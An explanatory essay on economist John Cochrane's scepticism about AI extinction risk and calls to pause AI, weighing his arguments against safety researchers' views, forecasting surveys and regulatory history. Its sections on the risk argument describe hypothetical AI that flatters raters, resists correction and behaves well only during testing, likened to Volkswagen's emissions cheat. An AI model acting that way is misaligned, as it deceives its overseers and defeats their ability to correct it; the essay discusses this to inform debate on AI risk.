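# John Cochrane on AI extinction risk and calls to pause AI

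## Cochrane and the appeals he was answering

John H. Cochrane is an American economist at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University, and is known for his work in finance and macroeconomics. Since 2023 he has also spoken and written about artificial intelligence. He rejects two claims that are usually made together: that AI may wipe out humanity, and that its development should therefore be halted or require a licence.

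Cochrane started out in physics. In *Gliding Through Life*, a Hoover Institution interview, he recalls typing letters to ask whether he could switch to economics for graduate school, and becoming a libertarian at about the time he learned economics at Berkeley. His textbook *Asset Pricing* derives the prices of shares, bonds and options from a single equation, p = E(mx), in which the price p is the expected value of a future payoff x, weighted by a discount factor m that is high when investors most want money. In *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level* he argues that prices adjust until the real value of government debt matches the surpluses that people expect the government to run to repay it. His best-known proposal on regulation, made after the 2008 financial crisis, was that banks should fund risky lending with shares instead of short-term debt that creditors can suddenly withdraw. He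 argued that this would make much of the detailed supervision of what banks own unnecessary.

He reaches a wider public through his blog, *The Grumpy Economist*, which the Hoover Institution describes as commentary "from a humorous free market point of view", and through the Hoover broadcast *GoodFellows*. Bill Whalen moderates the broadcast, and Cochrane usually appears with the historian Niall Ferguson and the retired general H.R. McMaster. He comments on AI but does not specialise in it. In *AI*, a Cato Institute podcast episode from July 2026, he called himself "a light user" who was waiting to see which model turned out best, though he hoped AI would prove as important as the steam engine. But he is in contact with economists who study the technology's dangers. A Hoover group he co-organises hosted the growth economist Chad Jones, who discussed whether society spends far too little on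 reducing AI's potential downsides, according to the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

### The argument for existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Fraud, unemployment and election propaganda are separate worries, even when the same people hold them. The argument that AI poses an existential risk has several steps, and a sceptic can reject any of them.

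The argument starts from the premise that AI systems may come to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including the design of better AI systems. Several of the largest laboratories are openly pursuing this goal, so the premise holds if they succeed.

The next concern is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern model rather than programming its aims line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs score well on examples or win approval from human raters. A good score shows that the model behaves well on the training cases, but not why. A model that tells the truth and one that tells raters what they like to hear can score almost equally well, then answer differently on later questions where the pleasant answer is false and the rater cannot check it.

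Misalignment alone would be an ordinary defect to fix, but the argument becomes alarming when the system resists the fix. A system will achieve more of almost any aim if nobody switches it off or changes the aim, and if it controls more money and computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence. It doesn't require malice or consciousness. A capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to plan around its developers' corrections, and to behave well in testing so that it gets released.

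If such a system is also better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people may lose the contest and with it control of the resources they live on. In most fields of engineering, people learn from accidents, but safety researchers fear that the first serious accident here could leave nobody able to learn from it. This is their sharpest disagreement with Cochrane.

People who accept the whole chain still disagree about how likely the outcome is. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A month earlier, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the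 very near term". Estimates like Irving's are judgements by informed people. They are not based on frequencies, since the event has never happened, so an economist used to pricing risks from data has some reason to ask what they are based on.

### Three appeals from the spring of 2023

The argument was two decades old when it reached the front pages. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, in mid-March 2023. Days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter now known as the pause letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause,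 the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. AI work in general could continue. The letter also called for lasting institutions and rules, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to.

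The letter gave several kinds of reasons for a pause. It asked whether humanity should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace it, and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation. It also asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away all jobs. This mix matters for reading Cochrane because a reply about misinformation addresses one of the letter's concerns but not the most serious one.

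Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued since the early 2000s that a machine smarter than people would be lethal unless its makers first learned how to give it the right aims. In *TIME* at the end of March 2023, he wrote that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth" would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lower the cap as methods improved, and track sales of the specialised chips. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

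The third appeal, in May 2023, no longer contained any remedies. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Because it was so short, people who agreed on little else could sign it. Bengio signed, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with him for work on neural networks. The heads of the three leading laboratories, none of whom had signed the pause letter, also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

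People can accept the forecast without supporting the pause. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the warning about extinction while their companies went on training larger models. One could also support a pause because of propaganda and unemployment while thinking extinction far-fetched. Cochrane rejects both the forecast and the pause, but his argument against one is not necessarily an argument against the other.

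### What his texts address

Cochrane first discussed the subject at length in the *GoodFellows* broadcast of 19 April 2023, three weeks after the *TIME* article. The Hoover Institution (2023) transcript opens with a clip in which two speakers agree that regulation usually follows a disaster, and one adds that this may be too late with AI, which "may be in control at that point". Whalen then turned to a newspaper column by Ferguson, who sided with Musk and thought the technology far more dangerous than people realised. Cochrane replied that "everybody's lost their minds on this one". He described the language models of the day as useful mimics, saw no emergency that called for stopping them, and doubted that American regulators could manage a pause or that China would join one.

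Cochrane speaks most directly about machines destroying people in this text, but even here his opponents were not defending that forecast. Ferguson mentioned Yudkowsky's view as the most apocalyptic and declined to go so far. He feared that machines able to imitate people would drive societies mad and poison their politics. McMaster said that AI would not kill anyone by itself, but that people using it would. Cochrane could therefore dismiss the robots of science fiction without anyone raising the argument about misaligned aims and resistance to correction. He answered Yudkowsky on timing, saying that the dangerous thing did not yet exist and that nobody had even conceived of it.

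Yudkowsky's forecast came up again on 8 August 2023, when the guest was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Whalen began by reading out Yudkowsky's sentence and asked Li whether AI is "destined" to end life on the planet (Hoover Institution, 2023). Yudkowsky's sentence was conditional on someone building a too-powerful system under present conditions. Li answered mostly by explaining why the public had suddenly noticed AI. Cochrane broke in to ask whether a model that predicts the next word merely passes on what people already know, or whether some logic of its own was emerging. He thought this technical question had to come before any speculation about robots taking over.

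McMaster then raised the idea of a moratorium, and Li described her worries about human dignity, then democracy and jobs. Cochrane responded to her mention of society's troubles by attacking the idea of a pause. He said that pausing language models would lead to censorship and that regulating them in advance would hurt both democracy and progress. These are among his strongest words against a pause in 2023, but he was responding to a fear about elections, not to the programme's opening sentence.

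His fullest written statement, the Just Relax essay, appeared in September 2024 in *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024) describes the book as a set of essays on AI and governance. Democracy is a major theme, and the contents listed at The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, include "Protected Democracy" by Lawrence Lessig and "Democracy 2.0" by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Cochrane argues against the view that AI threatens democracy and society and therefore needs extensive regulation. He argues that people have never foreseen the social effects of a major technology, so governments should wait to make rules until experience has shown what the problems are. He grants that AI "is not perfectly safe", but in the conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and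 Democracy*, he trusts competition, the rule of law and existing institutions to find and fix problems as they appear.

Chand Sooran, an admirer, condenses this in *Cochrane's Law* into a rule against regulating a new technology until there is enough experience to understand its full impact. The rule is stricter than Cochrane's essay, which allows regulation "once a concrete understanding of the problems has emerged". That could happen long before anyone understood the full impact of AI. Cochrane also accepts that cars and aeroplanes needed rules in their time.

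Cochrane writes in the essay that if people asked about all the dangers to economy, society and democracy, and not about AI alone, a great-power war, a deadly pandemic and several other calamities would rank ahead of the "vague dangers of AI". This conflicts with the extinction statement, which put AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. But the two rankings measure different things, since a danger can rank low as a threat to American democracy in the coming years and still carry some chance of ending the species. A commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post that recommended the essay to members of the effective altruism movement, shared Cochrane's distrust of government regulation but still favoured an international pause, and complained that he did not take existential risk seriously enough.

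By 2026 Cochrane was answering a different appeal. On 13 July sixteen Nobel laureates and many other economists and AI researchers released a statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents as a call to prepare for an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that Cochrane's reply on X began "You must be kidding". He developed it in a blog post titled "AI regulation" and on the Cato podcast hosted by the economist Ryan Bourne, whose *That Economists' Statement About AI* dates the conversation to the week after the statement. The post and the podcast deal mainly with jobs and with proposals to require official approval before companies release a model. When Bourne asked which risks should rank above unemployment, suggesting cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse,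 Cochrane put "the unknown unknowns" above them all, and extinction did not come up.

Calls to slow AI down returned strongly that September. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) quotes Amodei's demand that companies improve their models more slowly. Ferguson calls the sudden enthusiasm for a pause a "nonrational decision", although he expects AI to cause disasters on the scale of a pandemic or a financial crisis. Cochrane's video commentary of 17 November, Freedom Frequency's *Should AI Decide What You Pay?*, is about companies that use AI to charge customers different prices.

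It is unclear whether Cochrane ever replied to the extinction statement itself. None of these texts is about it, and the first came six weeks before it. The main evidence for his view of extinction is therefore the two 2023 broadcasts, in which he spoke off the cuff about that year's models. The essay and the 2026 texts set out his general case against acting early, but applying that case to extinction requires inference.

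## Why he doubts forecasts of AI catastrophe

### Mimicry and intelligence

In the Hoover Institution broadcast in April 2023, Cochrane dismissed the idea of a robot takeover because the technology was "so far, not intelligence, it is a mimic". His argument assumes that a language model only reproduces what people would say and, though he did not say this, that such a machine cannot become a danger in its own right. If both assumptions hold, the models of 2023 gave no reason to expect a catastrophe. Cochrane limited the claim about mimicry to the present, saying "for the moment" twice within a few sentences. Ferguson agreed that the machine only faked human intelligence, but he was frightened by how well it did so.

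By August Cochrane was less sure. He told Fei-Fei Li that, as he understood image recognition, people label 100,000 pictures and a computer runs "a big nonlinear regression on the pixels", fitting a formula that predicts the label from the pixels. On the same view, a language model only forecasts what people will say. But Cochrane had heard of emergent properties, abilities that appear in larger models although nobody trained for them, and he asked whether the models were becoming better than their training data. When Li suggested that the question needed a philosopher, he replied that he only wanted to know about capabilities.

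In the August Hoover Institution transcript, Li answered that a model could match Einstein asking the price of an apple but not Einstein writing down special relativity, because there was not enough training data for "today's AI" to make such a discovery. She also mentioned a study of call-centre workers whose work improved by 14% on average with AI help, with most of the gain going to novices. Cochrane took this to mean that the machine was still passing abilities from some humans to others, though he said again that he was hearing of "emergent intelligence and logic".

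Li was describing models that had learned mainly by predicting human text, but "mimic" no longer describes the best models. Since 2024 developers have also trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer, whether or not a person would have written it. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has since solved long-open mathematical problems, which had no existing solutions to copy. Software agents, which are models that carry out long jobs on a computer by themselves, often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Special relativity is arguably still a different kind of discovery, since Einstein had to choose new assumptions about space and time, while someone proving a conjecture already knows what statement to prove.

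Cochrane has seen some of this in his own work. In *Refine* (2026), a February post to his newsletter, he describes giving the draft of a booklet on inflation to an AI tool that criticises academic papers. The tool flagged a central argument that risked being circular, because he had inferred from the inflation of 2021 that people no longer expected the government to repay all its new debt, and then used that expectation to explain the inflation. It also flagged a sign error in the solution to a differential equation. He ranked the comments with the best he had received in his career, and wrote, "I don't know how you get here from 'predict the next word.'"

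The ability does not seem to depend on Refine. The economist Arnold Kling, in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled*, gave the booklet to a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could read only four chapters, but Kling thought one of its criticisms was as good as Refine's on the same issue. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* column reporting that several of the top five economics journals are trying Refine. Ben Golub, one of its creators, says there that it finds problems in at least a third of papers that have already been through referees at top journals. Golub has a product to sell, but if he is even roughly right, Refine finds problems that expert referees missed. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 people at the White House Council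 of Economic Advisers did when he ran it, though many of his former colleagues disagreed.

Cochrane still partly holds the older view. On the Cato Institute's July 2026 podcast, he described chatbots as a way of spreading knowledge from some humans to others. But he had already applied the comparison to himself in *I'm Ready to Be Automated*, published in Chicago Booth Review. He writes that most of his conversation consists of about a thousand stories, few of them original, which he produces in response to prompts. He expects AI to have trouble with the rest, the new ideas, but adds that he may be deluding himself about how original those are. If that much of an economist's work is recombination, a machine that only mimics could still do a lot.

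The unspoken premise is the weaker of the two. A model that predicts exactly what an expert hacker would type next can hack, and it does its victims the same harm whether or not it understands what a network is. Safety researchers therefore define the dangerous system by its performance. Nate Soares, president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he means an AI "better than the best human at every mental task". On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he said that chatbots "are not the end of the line", so even a correct description of today's chatbots would not answer his argument.

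The risk argument also requires that a capable system pursue aims and resist correction. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu complains that people equate goal-driven behaviour with intelligence, when plants and insects have goals too. Likewise, a machine that proves theorems may have no lasting aims. The results of 2025 and 2026 therefore refute the mimicry argument without establishing the forecast of catastrophe it was meant to counter.

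### The record of failed forecasts

Cochrane makes a historical argument that does not depend on how language models work. In passages of the Just Relax essay that Sooran reproduces, he says that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political consequences of a new technology, from movable type and the steam engine to the internet. By this argument, AI is another major technology, so forecasts of its effects on society, including terrible ones, deserve little belief. He doubts that scholars agree on such effects even in hindsight, and asks whether the industrial revolution advanced democracy or hindered it. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution uses the same reasoning against high estimates of existential risk, but allows that people can predict the short term imperfectly.

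When Cochrane first made this argument on *GoodFellows*, Ferguson interrupted to object that George Orwell had correctly foreseen the consequences of nuclear weapons in 1945. In "You and the Atom Bomb", published about two months after Hiroshima, Orwell argued that cheap weapons such as the musket had given ordinary people a chance against their rulers, but that only a few great industrial states could afford atomic bombs. He expected those states not to use the bomb on one another and to settle into what he called a "cold war". Cochrane replied that he had in mind the printing press, the steam engine and the computer.

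Orwell's one good forecast disproves "nobody ever" but is consistent with "hardly anybody." He also had advantages that a forecaster of superhuman AI lacks, since the bomb already existed and had essentially one use. But other forecasters can use his method. He picked one property of the technology and asked how it would affect the balance of power, without trying to predict the culture or economy of the atomic age. The argument for existential risk has the same form, but it starts from AI's ability to outperform people instead of the price of uranium. Cochrane and Ferguson disagree about whether AI is more like the printing press or the bomb, and examples of past technologies that resembled the printing press cannot settle that question.

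Yudkowsky has long answered this kind of objection with an analogy to chess. A spectator cannot predict a grandmaster's moves against a beginner but can predict who will win. By the same reasoning, failed forecasts of a technology's path are weak evidence against a forecast of where it ends. The analogy helps only someone who already accepts that AI will be more capable than humans and will act against them, which is most of what a sceptic doubts.

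Cochrane makes forecasts too. In April 2023 he said that earlier inventions brought "in the end, tremendously good things for all of us", and the essay predicts that "AI will follow the same path" as looms, cars and aeroplanes. If nobody can foresee the effects of a major technology, he cannot know that AI's will be benign. His best defence would be that people have survived every earlier invention. That is some evidence, but nobody would be alive to record the opposite outcome, and none of those inventions could make plans of its own.

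Economists who study catastrophes have often drawn the opposite conclusion from ignorance. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about a problem's structure fattens the tails of the forecast, making extreme outcomes more probable. Suppose that damages follow a bell curve with a known average. If an analyst also knows the standard deviation, which measures the curve's width, an outcome more than four standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in 30,000. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from three past observations, the chance of an outcome more than four estimated standard deviations above the average is about one in 70, because the true curve may be much wider than the observations suggest. More data would narrow the gap, but no data exist on encounters with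 superhuman machines.

Policymakers can still act despite this kind of ignorance. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh grants that expected values are hard to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities. He would still keep cost–benefit analysis, because without it economists lose a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. Jones (2026), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, says that nobody knows what automating intelligence will bring, but still thinks the catastrophic possibilities deserve to be taken seriously. He has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

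Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, quotes Anton Korinek, an organiser of the July 2026 economists' statement: "We are driving in the fog". Sooran finds this sort of reasoning absurd, since it asks people to predict what they have just called unpredictable. But a driver can slow down in fog without predicting anything. Cochrane's better reply is that slowing down also loses benefits, which are as hard to foresee as the dangers it avoids. His historical argument is as good a reason to distrust the advice to relax as it is to distrust a figure such as Irving's 50%.

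### A longer list of dangers

Cochrane ranks AI below war and pandemics as a danger because he suspects "narrow-focus bias", in which people who ask only about the dangers of AI overestimate them. He thinks AI should not get special treatment, since resources are limited.

Cochrane (2013) had made the argument ten years earlier, about climate change. He quoted the economist Robert Pindyck's point that society faces many unlikely disasters and cannot afford a strong response to them all. "If we treat all threats this way, we spend 10 times GDP", Cochrane added. He also argued that people who worry about one danger may miss another, and that people who worry about every danger cannot act at all. He allowed one exception. Cutting emissions might be worth a high cost if it prevented a runaway catastrophe from which later generations could not recover. He called this "a good point", and said that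 the case for a strong carbon tax would then depend on how likely such a catastrophe was. Human extinction fits that exception better than a warmer climate does, so by his own earlier standard, a list of other dangers cannot settle the matter without an estimate of how likely extinction is.

Pindyck later worked out the economics with Ian Martin. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each certain to halve future consumption unless people pay to prevent it. If only one disaster threatened, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. If the second were also coming, they would give up 40% to avert the first, because each further loss matters more when people are poorer. To avert both they would give up 60%, less than the 80% found by adding the two separate figures. If preventing each disaster costs 35%,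 averting either one while the other still threatens passes a cost–benefit test, but people do best to avert exactly one.

This supports Cochrane's point that no catastrophe should be judged in isolation, but not his ranking, because other dangers raise the value of averting each one. The size of the loss also matters a great deal. For a single certain disaster that destroys a fraction φ of consumption, the most people would pay in this example is 1 − 2/(1 + 1/(1 − φ)). That is 33% when φ is one half and 98% when φ is 0.99. Extinction is worse than any loss the formula covers, although nobody thinks it is certain.

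Economists have mostly put AI near the bottom of their lists of risks. An older column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, sets aside both uncontrollable AI and gamma-ray bursts as very speculative. Weitzman, writing with Gernot Wagner in the magazine Ensia, thought the chance that robots would take over the world "very, very small", partly because it had never happened. In Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2026), the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr is less worried about AI than about the social and political institutions around it. These are considered opinions, but none comes from a systematic comparison.

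In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts to estimate the risks from a range of dangers up to 2100. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. Specialists in each danger gave 3% and 0.55%. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, at 4% against about 2% for AI, while the specialists put AI first, at 12% against 8%. The superforecasters therefore agreed with Cochrane in ranking nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of mass death, but both groups ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction.

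AI researchers give higher numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One group was asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control the systems. Their median was 10%, although a disaster with one particular cause cannot be likelier than the same disaster from any cause. An economist could reasonably conclude that these respondents were not reporting a carefully worked-out probability. About 15% of the researchers invited took part, and the question also covers outcomes in which people survive without power.

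So the figures are uncertain, and advocates sometimes overstate them. Soares told The Great Simplification that "even the optimists" put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%, some 26 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. But the superforecasters' low estimates are also questionable. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and people who expected slow progress would naturally see little danger this century. Even a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which would put AI on most lists of serious dangers.

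A deeper difficulty is that the other risks on Cochrane's list are not separate from AI. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) describes AI as a means of mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, deception and attacks on computer networks, any of which could make war or institutional decay more likely. Cochrane also believes that a human-engineered virus caused COVID-19, and he writes that the research behind such viruses was what needed regulating. If AI lets more people do that research, part of the pandemic risk comes from AI. AI may also speed up vaccines and reduce the total risk, so this overlap does not prove that AI belongs at the top of the list, but a ranking that lists AI separately will undercount the risk from it.

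By July 2026 Cochrane was ranking dangers differently, and put "the unknown unknowns" above cyberattacks and military misuse. He was allowing that the largest dangers of AI may be ones that nobody can yet specify. He was not conceding the extinction forecast, since people have described a machine takeover for decades and it is hardly an unknown unknown. He immediately added that aeroplanes had been dangerous at first too, and that no regulator had told Orville Wright how to set the flaps.

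## Whether to act before harm appears

Cochrane's remark about Orville Wright is part of a wider argument for waiting. In his view, nobody can list a new technology's harms beforehand. They appear gradually, makers and users correct most of them, and governments write rules for the rest once they can weigh costs against benefits. He thinks rules written earlier block benefits and probably miss the real harm, because they are based on guesses. In the Just Relax essay, which Sooran quotes at length, Cochrane applies this argument to looms, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power, and concludes that "there has always been time to learn".

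Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes the mechanism as a learning curve. Firms make mistakes, improve their designs and lower their costs, so a rule that prevents mistakes also prevents improvement. If this holds for safety as well as price, a halt would leave AI about as dangerous as before, because engineers would have nothing new to learn from. The pause letter's plan depended on laboratories still being able to write useful safety protocols from what they already knew.

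### Learning from air crashes

Cochrane's main example is flight. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 "without killing air travel in the process". The early history supports him. In September 1908, a propeller broke on a plane flown by Orville Wright, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane crash. Connecticut began licensing pilots in 1911, but Congress passed no general safety law until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal pilot licences and aircraft inspections. Manufacturers had asked for the law because the public was afraid to fly. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

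The 737 is an awkward example for Cochrane because airlines could not carry passengers in it until federal regulators had certified the design in 1967. By then, half a century of experience had produced a system in which every new model needs approval before release, which is what he opposes for AI. He could fairly answer that aviation took decades to reach that stage and that chatbots are only a few years old.

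The plane's later history also shows how badly people can learn from a clear warning. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. American regulators let the model keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix, and grounded it only after another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Investigators could find the fault because each crash killed only the people on board and left others to study it.

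The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in an announcement that Cochrane mocked in July 2026, expects AI to transform the economy "on a vastly shorter timeline" than the Industrial Revolution. If the lab is right, the kind of corrections that took fifty years in aviation would have to be made within a few years.

### What prohibition has cost

Cochrane also argues that stopping a technology can do lasting damage. His weakest example is the Chinese treasure fleet. He writes that the emperors, fearing social change, banned ocean voyages in 1430, and on the Cato Institute podcast he added that they burned the ships and the plans. In 1430 the Xuande Emperor actually ordered the last of Admiral Zheng He's seven expeditions, which returned in 1433. The court then stopped paying for the voyages. They were expensive, the Mongols threatened the northern border, and civil officials resented the eunuchs who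 ran the fleet. Historians still dispute whether an official later destroyed the records.

The website HumanProgress blames the Ming edicts against private sea trade, but the first edict dates from 1371, a generation before Zheng He sailed. The government both ran and cancelled his fleet, so the cancellation is weak evidence about regulating private inventors. The trade ban would be a better example for Cochrane, since it kept Chinese merchants from trading legally overseas for most of two centuries.

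He is partly right about genetically modified crops. European farmers grow almost none, although Europe imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. But he is wrong to write that golden rice, which is enriched with vitamin A, "has saved the eyesight of millions". The Philippines approved it in 2021, and a guest article in AgFunderNews describes this as the first approval anywhere for commercial production. Farmers had grown only small amounts when a Philippine court revoked the permit in April 2024, five months before Cochrane's essay appeared. In 2026 he told Bourne that children "can't get" the rice, which is much closer to the truth.

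The corrected story helps his argument, because caution harmed the children whom the rice never reached. Ara's *Rice with fish and vegetables* (2025) reports that vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year. According to the AgFunderNews article, some 15 million children may have lost their sight during the 30 years it took to approve the crop. To reach that total, one has to use the highest estimate for every year and assume that the rice would have saved every child. One also has to count years when there was no rice to approve. Scientists published the first version in 2000, but it contained so little of the nutrient that they had to develop another, with about twenty times as much, by 2005. Still, harm to even a small fraction of 15 million children is terrible when the danger being avoided is one that nobody has been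 able to find.

Nuclear power is his best example, though he uses it on both sides of the argument. He describes it in one passage of the essay as a technology whose side effects people dealt with as they appeared, and in another as "regulated to death in the 1970s". AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* supports the second description, arguing that American regulators tightened their requirements until new plants were unprofitable, which probably slowed economic growth. High interest rates and weaker demand for electricity also discouraged orders. Coal supplied much of the electricity that new reactors would have produced, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have.

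But a 1954 law already required a federal licence to build or run a commercial reactor, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, and companies went on to build more than a hundred reactors. The tightening that Cochrane blames came later, when regulators had years of operating experience to draw on. This suggests that a rule's timing matters less than its content and how easy it is to loosen later.

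A country can usually reverse a mistaken ban, but that doesn't help a child who has already gone blind because of it. Waiting to regulate would have been the mistake in one of Cochrane's own examples, the virus research he blames for COVID-19. If he is right about the origin, a rule could have prevented the pandemic only if someone had written it before the virus escaped.

### Physics in 1923

In the April 2023 broadcast, Cochrane said, "Where we are with AI is about 1923", when "we've just discovered quantum mechanics", according to the Hoover Institution transcript. He argued that nobody had even thought of the AI war that might devour humanity, let alone developed it, so stopping AI would be like stopping quantum physics because it might one day lead to a bomb.

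His date is slightly early, since Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger published quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, but his argument still holds. A regulator in the 1920s could not have known what to forbid, because nobody had yet discovered the neutron. A ban on the whole subject would have prevented the invention of the transistor and the laser.

The same history shows how little time may remain once a danger becomes concrete. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. The physicist Leo Szilard acted before fission was discovered. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and got the British Admiralty to keep his patent on it secret. The analogy favours waiting only if we know that AI is now where nuclear physics was in 1923 rather than 1938. Ferguson disputed the date, saying that "we don't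 have a couple of decades to play with".

Ferguson also replied that if there had been a John Cochrane around between 1945 and 1969, there would presumably have been no conventions to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and many more states would have the bomb. The treaties do show that governments can restrain an arms race, but most of them came after the weapons had done harm, which is when Cochrane recommends acting. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after the First World War, and opened the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

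Governments have sometimes banned weapons preemptively. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had stationed them there, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before they had become ordinary weapons. Diplomats could describe each banned weapon in a sentence, but they would find it harder to describe an AI system that is dangerous because of what it has learned.

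Cochrane largely accepted the precedent. He told Ferguson, "I'm with you on this", and expected international agreements to limit AI on the battlefield as they limit other very dangerous weapons. In August he said that people could "see bad stuff develop" and then reach such agreements, without having to stop in ignorance. He went further at the end of the April discussion, when he said he thought an international conference could agree not to let AI pull the trigger and that AI should be connected to the real world "very slowly".

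These limits would be set before anyone had been hurt, so his position is less absolute than "wait and see". He was talking mainly about weapons, but his remark about connecting AI to the world applies more widely. Companies took that step within about three years of the broadcast, and software agents now run code, send messages and operate other programs with little supervision.

### Whether a survivable failure comes first

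The case for waiting depends on a warning shot, a limited and survivable failure that reveals a danger in time to correct it. Cochrane gave a good example when discussing Hiroshima in the August 2023 broadcast. According to the Hoover Institution transcript, he argued that the great powers learned from two small bombs how horrible nuclear war would be, and that without those bombs the United States and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have fought one. Ferguson thought the world might just have been lucky, especially over Cuba in 1962, though he agreed that the memory of the bombings restrained leaders.

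Earlier in the same broadcast, Cochrane wondered why terrorists had not done more damage with biological weapons, since such attacks had long been possible. McMaster replied that intelligence agencies worked every day to prevent them, and that ISIS had been trying to develop biological weapons when its enemies destroyed it in Syria. If he is right, such disasters have been rare partly because people acted before they happened.

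Safety researchers doubt there will be a warning about AI as clear as Hiroshima. Yudkowsky says that developers must get a system's aims right on the "first critical try", the first time they run something able to kill everyone, because extinction would leave no second attempt. Until then they can practice only on weaker systems, and a method may work on those for a reason that doesn't hold for stronger ones. For example, people who catch a weak model's false answers may miss those of a model that knows far more than they do.

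Tests may not supply the warning either, if a misaligned system behaves well in order to be released. A cracked wing breaks on the test rig much as it would in the air, so a closer comparison is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and fully cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers planned that deception, whereas the fear about AI is that training could produce something similar without anyone intending it.

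Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, takes the opposite view. In a 2017 essay, "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", he argued that superintelligent machines will not suddenly appear in a world otherwise like today's. He expected merely unpleasant machines to come first, then more intelligent and belligerent ones, before anyone builds one that wants to destroy people, and he expected people to change the technology along the way.

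This applies Cochrane's argument to the danger he says least about. The argument works if progress is gradual and bad aims become visible while the machines are still weak, but not if machines go from annoying to lethal within a few months, or if developers train away the visible symptoms without fixing the cause.

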